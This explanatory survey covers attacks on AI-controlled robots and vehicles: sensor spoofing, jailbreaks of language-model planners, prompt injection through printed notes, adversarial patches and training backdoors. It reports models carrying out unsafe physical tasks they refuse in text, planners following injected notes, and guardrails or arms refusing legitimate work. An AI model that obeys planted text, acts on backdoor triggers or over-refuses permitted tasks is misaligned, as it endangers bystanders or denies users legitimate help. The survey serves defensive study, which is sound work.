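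The next step is to authenticate the signal that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a service that will do this, but Galileo is still qualifying the service's critical parts. Authentication should make forgery much harder, but a jammed receiver would still have no position, so a drone that depends on satellite positioning needs another way to navigate or land.

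### Lidar

A lidar measures distances by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections, which gives a car or robot a three-dimensional picture made of points. False pulses can add fake objects to this picture or hide real ones. Until recently, researchers had demonstrated this only at short range, against lidars that stood still or moved at walking pace.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), extended the range to 110 metres and the speed to 60 km/h. With one commercial lidar, they hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. At 60 km/h, the car needs about that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. A person drove the car in these tests, so they don't show how a self-driving car would have responded.

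The team therefore ran a slower test with a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, a widely used open-source driving program. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it hit the car at 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

The attack has practical limits. The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and they describe their equipment as costly. They disclosed the problem to self-driving car companies before publishing, and acknowledge that services such as Waymo's robotaxis may have protections. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) adds that inserting false objects requires precise aim and timing and constant contact with the sensor, so it is hard to sustain against a moving machine. Hiding objects requires less exact timing.

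Newer lidars can partly recognise their own light. They vary the timing of their pulses or give them a pattern, called a fingerprint, and ignore reflections that don't match. Manufacturers introduced this to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also makes spoofing harder. Sato and colleagues tried a modified attack on a lidar with fingerprinting. It always succeeded beyond 50 metres when the car drove at 60 km/h, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. At that range the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack may have contributed little.

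A fingerprint is a lidar's closest equivalent to a digital signature, but engineers can't strengthen it as freely as they can lengthen a cryptographic key. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses, and the extra light could harm people's eyes. Using more of the available power for authentication would also shorten the lidar's range. Cameras can't use fingerprints because they rely on light from other sources.

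An attack that hides an object fills part of the lidar's picture with random points, and Sato and colleagues think software could recognise the pattern fairly easily. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) points out that the remaining points are close to pure noise and contain too little information to reconstruct the scene. A car could therefore detect that its lidar had stopped working in one direction without being able to tell whether anyone was standing there. Sato and colleagues suggest that the car slow down, as human drivers should when they can't see.

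Robots also use lidar to find their own position by matching their scans against a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing of this kind of positioning over a long drive. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how electromagnetic interference, rather than light, could change a lidar's output.

### Sound and motion sensors

A drone stays level using gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. The cheap versions contain tiny moving structures on a chip, and sound can shake them. In 2015, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST used sound to disturb 7 of the 15 gyroscope models they tested. One of their two test drones crashed in all 20 trials. Two years later, a team led by the University of Michigan used sound to distort the output of about three-quarters of the 20 accelerometer models it tested.

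These results are nearly a decade old and don't show how current drones would respond. Sound also weakens quickly with distance, different sensors respond to different sounds, and a casing or foam can muffle the sound. An attacker would usually have to be close to the machine and know which sensor it contained.

### Altered road signs

Stickers on a stop sign can make a vision model misread the sign even though the camera records it accurately. A misleading image can affect a vision-language-action (VLA) model in a similar way. Academic papers have reported high success rates for such attacks since 2018, nearly always against models that the researchers ran themselves.

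Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of these published methods on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They drove the cars at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and recorded whether each car's display showed the sign. Across 30 combinations of car, sign and method, the attack never worked in 28 and worked every time in two, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent against models the attacks weren't designed for.

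Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had detected until they had driven past it, even if the researchers hid it for a full minute. This may help explain the difference. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed throughout the approach, since the car can remember a sign after seeing it for only a second. But the same memory makes it easier to fake a sign, because the car has to detect the fake only once.

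Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The attackers also designed their stickers using other models, without access to the cars' own. Somebody who obtained a car's model might do better. The results show that a high success rate against a laboratory model is weak evidence that an attack will work on a car on sale, and that at least one current car reliably missed an altered stop sign.

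### How many false sensors a machine can tolerate

If no single reading can be authenticated, a machine can still compare several. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, gives an exact answer to how far this can go. It describes the machine with two equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + a(k)

Here x(k) is the state at time step k, a list of numbers such as a robot's position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the commands u(k). The readings are y(k), and C specifies what each sensor measures. The last term, a(k), is the false part of the readings. It is zero for every sensor that is not under attack and can take any value for one that is. The defender knows A, B and C, the commands and the readings, but not which sensors are under attack.

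A system is observable if unfalsified readings over time are compatible with only one state. For a robot rolling towards a wall, one distance sensor makes position and speed observable, because the change between two readings gives the speed. A speedometer alone doesn't, because its readings are the same however far away the wall is. To test for observability, engineers stack the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the length of the state list. The system is observable exactly when the stack has rank n, which means that no two states produce the same readings.

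Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a defender can recover a system's state while s of its sensors are under attack. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) states the condition most conveniently: recovery is possible exactly when the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

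To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. If the removed sensors are divided into two groups of s, an attacker can falsify one group's readings so that one group fits the first state and the other fits the second. No algorithm can determine which group is false.

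The argument also works in reverse. If two different states can both explain the readings, each with at most s false sensors, then at most 2s sensors conflict with either state. The readings from the other sensors fit both states and can't distinguish between them, so removing the conflicting sensors leaves a system that isn't observable.

For example, suppose three identical distance sensors face a wall, and two read 2 metres while the third reads 0.5 metres. If at most one is false, the wall is 2 metres away. This matches the theorem, because the remaining sensor can still measure the distance after any two are removed. If two sensors were false and both read 0.5 metres, the majority reading would be wrong. Tolerating s false sensors takes 2s + 1 sensors, so tolerating two takes five. Four sensors can still tolerate only one, because two false readings could tie with two true ones. Two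 sensors are enough to detect a single false reading, because they disagree, but the robot can't tell which one is false.

Attacked sensors must therefore always be a minority. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for almost all choices of A and C, a system can tolerate attacks on any minority of its sensors. But engineers don't choose sensors at random. A drone might have one satellite receiver and four sensors that measure only its speed. If an attacker shifts the receiver's position by a constant 50 metres, all five readings are exactly what they would be if the drone really were 50 metres away. The drone has five sensors but can't tolerate even one attack, because only the receiver measures position.

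Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computing. The best method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every large system. A robot with ten sensors has only 1,024 possible sets, so the difficulty hardly matters there. For larger systems, Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it can fail in some cases that the slower one would solve.

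### What breaks the guarantee

The theorem assumes exact readings. In practice, three sensors measuring the same distance might read 2.00, 2.03 and 2.06 metres, and nobody could tell whether an attacker had shifted one of them by a few centimetres. The damage in this example is small if the robot uses the middle reading, which always lies between the two untampered ones, whatever the third sensor reads. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the theory to noisy readings, where a defender can hope to limit the error but not remove it.

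Small errors can still be dangerous to machines that move close together. Most drone defences ignore false GPS shifts of up to 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors look the same, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*. This is often acceptable for a drone flying alone. In a swarm, each drone adjusts its path to its neighbours' positions, so a slight shift in one drone's position can make the others collide.

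The theorem also assumes that the matrix A is correct. If a wheel slips on a wet floor or a gust catches a drone, the machine moves differently from what the model predicts, and accurate sensor readings look false. Engineers can allow for this by tolerating larger disagreements between the sensors and the model, but an attacker can then send false signals that stay within the tolerance. If they tolerate less, the machine raises false alarms. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) extends the result to machines that linear equations describe badly, but it still requires a good model and fewer than half of the sensors to be under attack.

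The most serious problem is that the theorem is stated in terms of the number of attacked sensors, and one attack can deceive many sensors at once. A single radio transmission reaches every satellite receiver on a drone. If there are five receivers, all five give the same wrong position, and the number of attacked sensors is five. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work on a signal that also preserves the distances between receivers across a wide area, so comparing the receivers would not expose the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls the corresponding weakness in drone swarms a "structural blind spot".

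Lidars have a different version of this problem. Several lidars on one car would interfere with each other if they scanned the same area, so Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect that usually only one covers each direction. A car with four lidars may therefore have only one that can detect a pedestrian in front of it.

### Comparing different kinds of sensor

Engineers should count independent kinds of signal, not devices. A false satellite signal doesn't affect a camera or a gyroscope. A drone that knows where it started can add up its own movements from there, a method called dead reckoning, and compare the result with its GPS position. The comparison has to allow for drift and works best over short periods, because small errors in the motion sensors accumulate.

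*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that used this idea. A team at East Texas A&M University trained AI models to recognise spoofing from a drone's motion, without any GPS data. The team used records of 96 real flights, 54 of them with controlled spoofing, and kept 22 whole flights for testing. That is a small test for a safety device, because even a detector that made no mistakes in 22 flights could plausibly be wrong in one flight out of ten.

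Dead reckoning can also protect robots that navigate by lidar. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a spoofing attack that works in cities and indoors, and a defense that detects it by comparing lidar with motion sensors. The defense reduces the drift caused by the attack but doesn't eliminate it.

Combining different kinds of sensors helps only if the software gives enough weight to the ones that are not under attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces how a false signal leads to a crash. For several lidar attacks, one condition for a crash is that the software gives lidar the most weight when it combines sensor data. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues say that current self-driving cars rely heavily on lidar and that combining sensors is far from a sufficient defence. Cameras and radars have their own weaknesses, and each additional sensor costs money and may give attackers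 another way in. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of perception that combines sensors among the problems researchers have overlooked.

To recover its position after one kind of signal fails, a machine would need three independent kinds of signal, each sufficient to determine its position. Few consumer robots have that many. Two kinds are more realistic, and when they disagree, the machine can detect that something is wrong but not which signal is right.

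### Why phones cope with false locations

Phones accept false signals too. The television channel 1+1's *Українці раптово опиняються в Перу* (2026) reports that phones in Ukraine, where spoofing accompanies air-raid alerts, have placed their owners in Peru. Phones have no special defence against this, but their owners can see that the location is absurd and ignore it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* calls spoofing a nuisance when it misleads a phone or a car's navigation display, but a serious safety risk in aviation and shipping.

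An autonomous drone acts on the false position without a person checking it. It corrects its course, measures again with the same false signal and corrects further. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that small errors grow in loops like this, whether or not an attacker caused them. They say the programs inside a robot rarely pass on how uncertain their results are, so the robot often carries on at full speed when it should slow down or look again. Sharing that uncertainty would give a robot something like the phone owner's doubt about Peru, but its designers would still have to decide what it should do when its position is uncertain.

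## Learned policies: harmful motion from permitted inputs

A robot's learned policy may output a harmful movement even when the robot measures its surroundings correctly, exchanges only authentic messages and runs only software its maker signed. In the kitchen example, a guest's note in view of the camera could cause this. Researchers have tested such notes, along with deceptive requests, patterned objects, altered images and hidden triggers. The results depend heavily on how the policy turns its inputs into movement.

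### How a VLA model produces a movement

Besides the camera images and the instruction, a vision-language-action (VLA) model usually receives the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. For a typical arm it outputs seven numbers at each step:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, g)

The first three values are the distances the gripper should move along each axis, the next three are the angles it should turn through, and g opens or closes it. A controller converts these into joint movements.

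OpenVLA, one of the first open-source VLA models, produces these numbers much as a chatbot produces words. It divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and represents each interval by a token, the unit of text that a language model predicts (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *AttackVLA*). Seven tokens specify one small movement. If the gripper could move at most 5 centimetres either way in one step, each interval would be about 0.4 millimetres wide.

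Other models, such as π0 and RDT, use a separate action module instead of tokens. The module starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth sequence of movements. A variant called π0-fast uses tokens but compresses each sequence into fewer of them.

All these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RDT's developers trained it on more than a million recorded movements from 46 datasets. The model tends to move as the demonstrators did in scenes that looked similar, and nobody writes it a rule about hot pans and bystanders.

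Many robots instead use a language model as a planner. The planner reads the request and writes a list of steps or a short program, using only skills that engineers have already built, such as driving to a place or picking up an object. Conventional software then carries out each skill. The robot can do only what these skills allow, and another program can check the readable plan before anything moves. A VLA model may output only a movement command, such as "move 4 millimetres to the left", without a plan.

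The two designs have begun to merge. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models that command a gripper directly from camera images, with no training for that robot.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Ordinary software is designed to keep commands separate from data. A photo app can display a picture of a sign that says "delete everything" without deleting anything, because no part of the app treats the picture's contents as a command. When a program does run data as a command, engineers consider it a bug. The Unitree robots that ran text they should only have stored had this kind of bug.

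A VLA model by design converts the instruction and the images into long lists of numbers and computes the movement from all of them together. Training may have taught the model to give more weight to the owner's request than to the words on a cereal box, but no rule enforces this tendency. Liu and colleagues point out that the vision system may read a malicious note correctly. The mistake comes afterwards, when the model treats the note as a command.

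An attacker therefore doesn't need a flaw in any program. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two routes for harmful text. An attacker can alter the task before it reaches the robot, for example through a compromised task queue, or put the text where the robot's camera will see it. Perfect device security would keep intruders out of the task queue, but the robot would still need its camera to see the room, including any text an attacker had put there.

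### Persuading a language-model planner

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested three systems: Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia; Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner; and Unitree's Go2 robot dog. They chose seven harmful tasks each for Dolphins and Jackal, such as hitting pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and tried every task five times. Plain requests succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts on Dolphins and 1 of 35 on Jackal. RoboPAIR, a program that uses other language models to reword a request, succeeded in all 35 attempts on both.

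*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that RoboPAIR also succeeded every time on the Go2, where the attacker could only talk to the robot. Simpler rewordings, made without automated search, succeeded in 30 and 32 of the 35 attempts on Jackal. In the Dolphins test, success meant only that the model wrote a plan for a crash, and no car was involved.

These planners are now old, and developers have since put much more effort into training chat models to refuse harmful requests. Sun and colleagues tested whether that training carries over to robots. They gave seven 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five unsafe tasks on a two-armed robot. One was to stab a doll. The others sounded more ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air.

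When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18 and 25 per cent of the time, depending on the interface. On the physical robot, they refused 18 per cent of 612 trials in which they commanded gripper positions and 41 per cent of 252 trials in which they commanded joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when it controlled the physical arms.

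Poor perception explains part of this, since the models often misidentified the objects. But even when the models were told what the objects were, the refusal rate in simulation was only 18 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour them together, which would produce toxic gas. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in the 174 runs where it complied with the burner request, although Sun and colleagues found that the models raised these hazards when asked in text.

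The study is limited in that the stabbing target was a doll, each task had only one wording, and an AI model labelled the simulated runs. The 2026 results suggest that an attacker may not need persuasion, because an ordinary request may be enough in a room where carrying it out is dangerous. They don't show that newer models are easier to persuade than Jackal's planner was. Jackal refused nearly all plain requests, but most of those requests named the harm, whereas four of the five in 2026 didn't.

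Predicting a movement's consequences should reduce harmful motion but hasn't eliminated it so far. World-action models predict how a scene will change as well as how the robot should move. In simulation, *JailWAM* (2026) found instructions that led several of these models to move the robot unsafely.

### Words and objects in the scene

Someone who can't give a robot instructions may still be able to leave something in front of it. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real workspace where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Each photograph included a printed note, which was either one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless control. Three planning models then produced plans for the arm, in 5,670 trials altogether.

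The misleading notes worked in 27.0 per cent of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. When a model followed a note, its reasoning almost always mentioned it, but the reasoning also often mentioned notes that the model did not follow. The models differed in how often they detected the text and how often they followed it. The arm never moved in these tests, and the most serious error it could have made was to put a banana in the wrong basket.

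Attacks have succeeded more often in tests with more at stake. *CHAI* (2025) used specially designed signs to change the decisions of models for landing drones, driving and tracking objects, with success rates of up to 93 per cent. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the signs also misled a real robotic vehicle in more than 87 per cent of attempts. In that paper's own experiment, which used misleading labels in simulated homes, a robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes.

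Samarakoon and colleagues tested three measures against the notes: telling the robot to ignore all text it sees, hiding the text from the model, and having the model check its plan a second time. All three made the notes much less successful, but they may interfere with jobs that require reading labels. Ignoring text can also be dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o overlooked a handwritten warning about wet paint. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. A driverless car has to obey a road worker's sign, though it cannot check who is holding it.

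Objects without text can also mislead a VLA model. Yang and colleagues designed a small patterned ball and placed it in view of robots running π0 and RDT. Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball reduced average task success by 31 to 40 per cent, and in cluttered scenes success fell to about 2 per cent. On a real two-armed robot, the ball kept just over 80 per cent of its effect. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which studied other camera-driven policies, also found that such objects lost little of their effect outside simulation.

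Yang and colleagues needed no access to the models' internals, which makes their attack one of the more realistic ones. However, they measured task failure, which is usually harmless. An arm that misses a cup is a nuisance, but the same error could injure someone if the arm were carrying boiling water.

### Small changes to the image

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, object to studies that count every malfunction as a safety problem. They counted an attack as successful only if it made the robot break a limit derived from ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for robots that work beside people. A robot might break a limit by moving its arm too fast, for example, or by coming too close to a person while holding a knife.

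Attacks that slightly changed the camera images of two small policies, ACT and Baku, succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average across nine tasks, with rates for individual tasks ranging from 10 to 100 per cent. In 4 of 10 trials on a real arm, the robot turned its knife towards a nearby person and approached them. The researchers had applied the attack to recorded images and replayed the resulting movements on the arm, so these trials don't show that the attack would work live.

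The attacker also needed a lot of access. The attack succeeded half the time with full knowledge of ACT and one time in ten without it. The attacker also had to alter images inside the robot's data stream after the camera had taken them, which perfect device security would have prevented. The attack as demonstrated supports protecting the connection between camera and model, but it doesn't show that device security is insufficient.

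An attacker can avoid this requirement by placing a patch or object in front of the camera. Li, Zhao and colleagues ran many published attacks on three VLA models under the same simulated conditions. The table shows average success rates for three of the attacks.

| Kind of attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch in view of the camera makes the task fail | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
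| A changed image freezes the arm | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| Extra text in the instruction freezes the arm | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |

Most earlier studies had tested only OpenVLA, which was the most vulnerable of the three. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the simple way it divides movements into intervals, though the models also differ in other ways. A successful attack on one open model is therefore weak evidence about another, let alone about a commercial robot.

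They also printed the patch and tried it on a real arm running π0-fast. The arm failed 42.5 per cent of the time, a higher rate than in simulation. But the patch may have caused few of these failures. They counted every failed task as a successful attack, and another version of the model on the same arm completed only 60 per cent of its tasks when nobody attacked it.

*EnvTrap* (2026) measures attack success better by running each policy in matched pairs of scenes, one safe and one hazardous. It counts an attack as successful only if the robot completes the task without harm in the safe scene and causes harm in the hazardous one.

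### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the model act harmfully when a certain cue, or trigger, appears and behave normally otherwise. Li, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors that made VLA models carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The backdoors worked in 48 to 75 per cent of simulated trials, depending on the model, and in half the trials on the real arm.

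Backdoors in language-model planners have been more reliable. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University, 2025; accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026) planted backdoors in planners built on seven language models. The planners wrote the intended harmful plan in 97 to 100 per cent of cases when a trigger was present, and behaved normally at least 99.4 per cent of the time when it was absent. On everyday tasks in a simulated home, they did about as well as clean planners, so testing the robot on household chores would not have revealed the backdoor.

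Those rates are for written plans. The hardware evidence is one demonstration, in which a robot with a toy knife made a cutting motion on a toy hand. The language models were also fairly small, and the attacker had to supply the training data or influence the training itself.

An attacker could plausibly get that access. Al Nahian and colleagues left the main language model untouched and altered only a small add-on that adapts it to a particular job, such as kitchen work. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, quotes one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, who points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

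Device security helps with part of this. It would keep an intruder out of the training servers, and a signature would reveal whether anyone had swapped the model after its maker approved it. But if the maker has unknowingly trained on poisoned data, it will sign a model that already contains the backdoor. Companies can reduce the risk by recording where each dataset came from, limiting who may contribute, and vetting suppliers. Software companies take the same precautions with outside code, but they can also read that code, whereas nobody can yet reliably find a hidden trigger by inspecting a model's billions of numbers.

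### From the laboratory to a robot in use

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and open research models, and the attackers often knew the model's internals or had taken part in its training. Each of these conditions makes an attack more likely to succeed. *When Prompts Control Robots* inserted harmful text directly into the model's observations. It calls its success rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the words. Altered road signs that worked well in laboratories rarely worked on commercial cars, and attacks on VLA models could show a similar drop in success outside the laboratory.

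The strongest evidence from hardware comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran 864 trials on a real robot with recent commercial models. They used little or no trickery, so the results are better evidence of whether models recognise harm than of what a skilled attacker could add. Such an attacker might succeed more often than the published rates suggest, because manufacturers have little experience in defending against these attacks.

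Liu and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on attacks through cameras and attacks on the commands that models send to a robot's skills and controllers. Researchers have studied attacks on a robot's long-term memory much less, though false information stored there could keep causing harm after the note that introduced it is gone.

### What a body adds

Signed software and access control stop an outsider from replacing the model, adding images to its data stream or posing as the owner. But neither can check whether pouring water is safe at a given moment.

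Laptops and phones now have the same problem, because chat assistants read web pages, emails and photographs that may contain hostile instructions. A sentence in an email can cause an assistant with access to the mailbox to forward a private document. The models had this weakness before they were used to control robots.

Harmful responses to permitted inputs are a more serious problem in robots than in chatbots. A person can usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a robot acts immediately and may cause an irreversible injury. Anyone who can enter the room can also give the robot input without an account or password.

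Whether a robot's motion is harmful also depends on context. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A chatbot can refuse certain requests almost regardless of who asks, but no list of forbidden requests would separate the safe pour from the harmful one.

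In other respects, a robot's body limits what an attacker can do. A note on a kitchen counter reaches one robot, whereas a malicious web page can reach millions of assistants. An object meant to mislead a robot has to work from the robot's distance and angle and in the available light. The damage is also limited by the robot's strength and speed, so a small vacuum cleaner can do little harm even if its model is badly confused. However, a trigger planted in a model can affect many robots, because every robot that uses the model would have it.

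### Guardrails and their cost

Developers can train the model to refuse unsafe requests, or add a guardrail, a separate program that inspects the request, the plan or each action and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails in a simulated home, using 300 unsafe instructions disguised by five kinds of jailbreak and 300 safe instructions. The results below used GPT-4o as the planner, and a second model gave similar results.

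| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions that led to harm | Safe instructions wrongly blocked | Running time compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 1 |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules, checks each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: trained classifier, checks the request's text | 20.1% | 2.7% | about 1 |
| RoboSafe: a language model reasons about each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 |

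RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it did so by blocking most tasks, including safe ones. With it, the robot completed 11 per cent of its safe tasks, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail. Llama Guard seems to offer the best balance between preventing harm and allowing safe tasks, but a household that made 30 requests a day would still have a safe request refused on most days, and a fifth of the disguised harmful instructions would still succeed.

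RoboGuard falls in between. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), it uses a language model to translate general safety rules into formal logic for the current scene, then mechanically checks the plan against that logic. It reduced harm to 23.9 per cent but nearly tripled running time. The mechanical check is exact, but its value depends on whether the language model interprets the scene correctly and chooses the right rules.

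Wang, Wang and colleagues tested two guardrails with and without camera images. Both did worse with the images, although seeing the scene should help if harm depends on it. For Llama Guard, harm rose from 20.1 to 28.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the images, which mostly show harmless household objects, biased it towards judging the request safe. Better vision models may change this, but for now a camera image alone doesn't give a guardrail the context that Pappas has in mind.

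Some plans are harmful even though each step is harmless on its own. A robot might put someone's medicine in a cardboard box and, several steps later, throw the box away. The Binghamton group's defence, PROTEA, is designed for such cases. It removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene, then has a language model judge the plan one step at a time while keeping a record of what has changed.

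In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested it with six language models as judges, using harmless household plans and versions to which they had added harmful steps. Each judge first read the whole plan at once. At least 90 per cent of the alarms were correct, but the weakest judge caught only 51 per cent of the harmful plans, while the best caught 96 per cent.

PROTEA considerably improved the three weakest judges. It made the stronger ones worse, because judging each step in isolation led them to flag harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93 to 69 per cent, and the judge caught no more harmful plans than before. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. PROTEA also relies on an accurate description of the room and a judge that nobody has tampered with.

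Plan checking works for planners because they produce written plans. A VLA model that outputs only small movements produces no plan for PROTEA to check, and the defences that Li, Zhao and colleagues tried against their own backdoor on OpenVLA did poorly. Adding noise to the images made no difference. Screening the instructions with a language model reduced the backdoor's success rate from 75 to 55 per cent. Adding a protective instruction to every request reduced it to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks as well. For these models, a safety filter that checks the movements after the policy outputs them may be more promising.

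## Harm with no attacker: alignment problems that hardware adds

Even if every device were perfectly secure and nobody tried to mislead the robot with a note, a patterned object or a hidden trigger, the kitchen arm could still swing a hot pan into someone. Ma and colleagues argue that in many failures of this kind, every part, including the language model and the machinery, does its own job correctly, and the harm comes from how the parts interact with each other and with the room.

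The paper makes four claims: a sensible plan can be physically unsafe, the same action has different effects in different states, small errors grow, and safe steps can add up to an unsafe whole. Because it is a survey, it supports these claims with examples from other research and doesn't measure how often such failures happen. If factory robots have had these problems for decades, engineers may already know how to handle them.

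### Sensible plans that are physically unsafe

One of the survey's examples is a request to grasp a fragile glass quickly. A robot can choose the right glass, understand the request and still drop it. A gripper that presses on both sides of a glass with force N can lift it without slipping only if

2μN ≥ m(g + a)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between the glass and the gripper, m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and a is the upward acceleration. If the glass has a mass of 300 grams, the gripping force is 5 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.4, the gripper can hold 4 newtons, which allows an acceleration of about 3.5 m/s². If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, the gripper can hold only 2.5 newtons. The glass weighs 2.9 newtons, so it slips however slowly the robot lifts it. The word "quickly" doesn't specify any of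 these numbers, and squeezing harder to be safe may break the glass.

Ma and colleagues blame this partly on training data. Writers often use words like "push" and "lift" but rarely mention the point of contact, the direction of the force or the friction.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem by accident in *Butter-Bench*, where language models steered a small wheeled robot around an office. One model directed the robot down a flight of stairs. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that the robot had wheels, but nobody could list every such limitation of a more complex machine. Later, a model trying to warn people about some stairs moved the robot closer to take a photograph, misjudged the distance and drove it off the edge.

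Factory robots can drop things too. An arm will fling a part across the room if its programmer sets the acceleration too high. But the programmer sets it once and tests it with the actual part, and the arm then repeats the same movement thousands of times. A learned policy chooses a new movement for each object, often one that nobody has tested.

### The same action in different states

Pushing a bowl towards the edge of a table may be a sensible way to clear space, but it is dangerous if a toddler is sitting underneath. Control engineers write this as s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)), where the next state depends on both the current state s and the action a. Opening the feed valve on a dry boiler is an older example of the same problem.

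The difference between robots and digital systems is how accurately each can determine its state. A program can list a folder's contents before deleting them and get an exact answer, but a robot has to estimate how slippery the bowl is, and no sensor can detect that a child is about to run in from the hall. Ma and colleagues draw the contrast differently, saying that identical inputs to digital systems produce identical outputs. That is too strong, because a command to delete everything in the current folder may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

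### Errors that grow

Suppose that a robot's gripper is off course by e(k) at step k, that each step multiplies the existing error by λ, and that each step also adds a small new error ε:

e(k+1) = λe(k) + ε

If λ is 0.5, the robot halves its existing error at every step and never strays by more than 2ε. If λ is 1.1, the existing error grows by 10% at every step, and a new error of 0.1 millimetres per step puts the gripper almost 12 centimetres off course after 50 steps.

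Engineers who design a controller by hand can usually calculate whether its errors will shrink, but training a policy to imitate demonstrations gives no such assurance. Demonstrations mostly show movements that go well, so they may never show how to recover from being 2 centimetres off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control systems that look benign. The problem is provably worse in this sense for physical systems than for text, because errors grow much more slowly, at most polynomially, when a model imitates sequences of discrete tokens.

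The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that every robot model behaves this way. The exponential growth disappears if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the machine is inherently unstable, as a balancing robot may be, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this growth. The robot has to practise, or engineers have to add a conventional controller that corrects its errors.

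### Safe steps that add up to an unsafe whole

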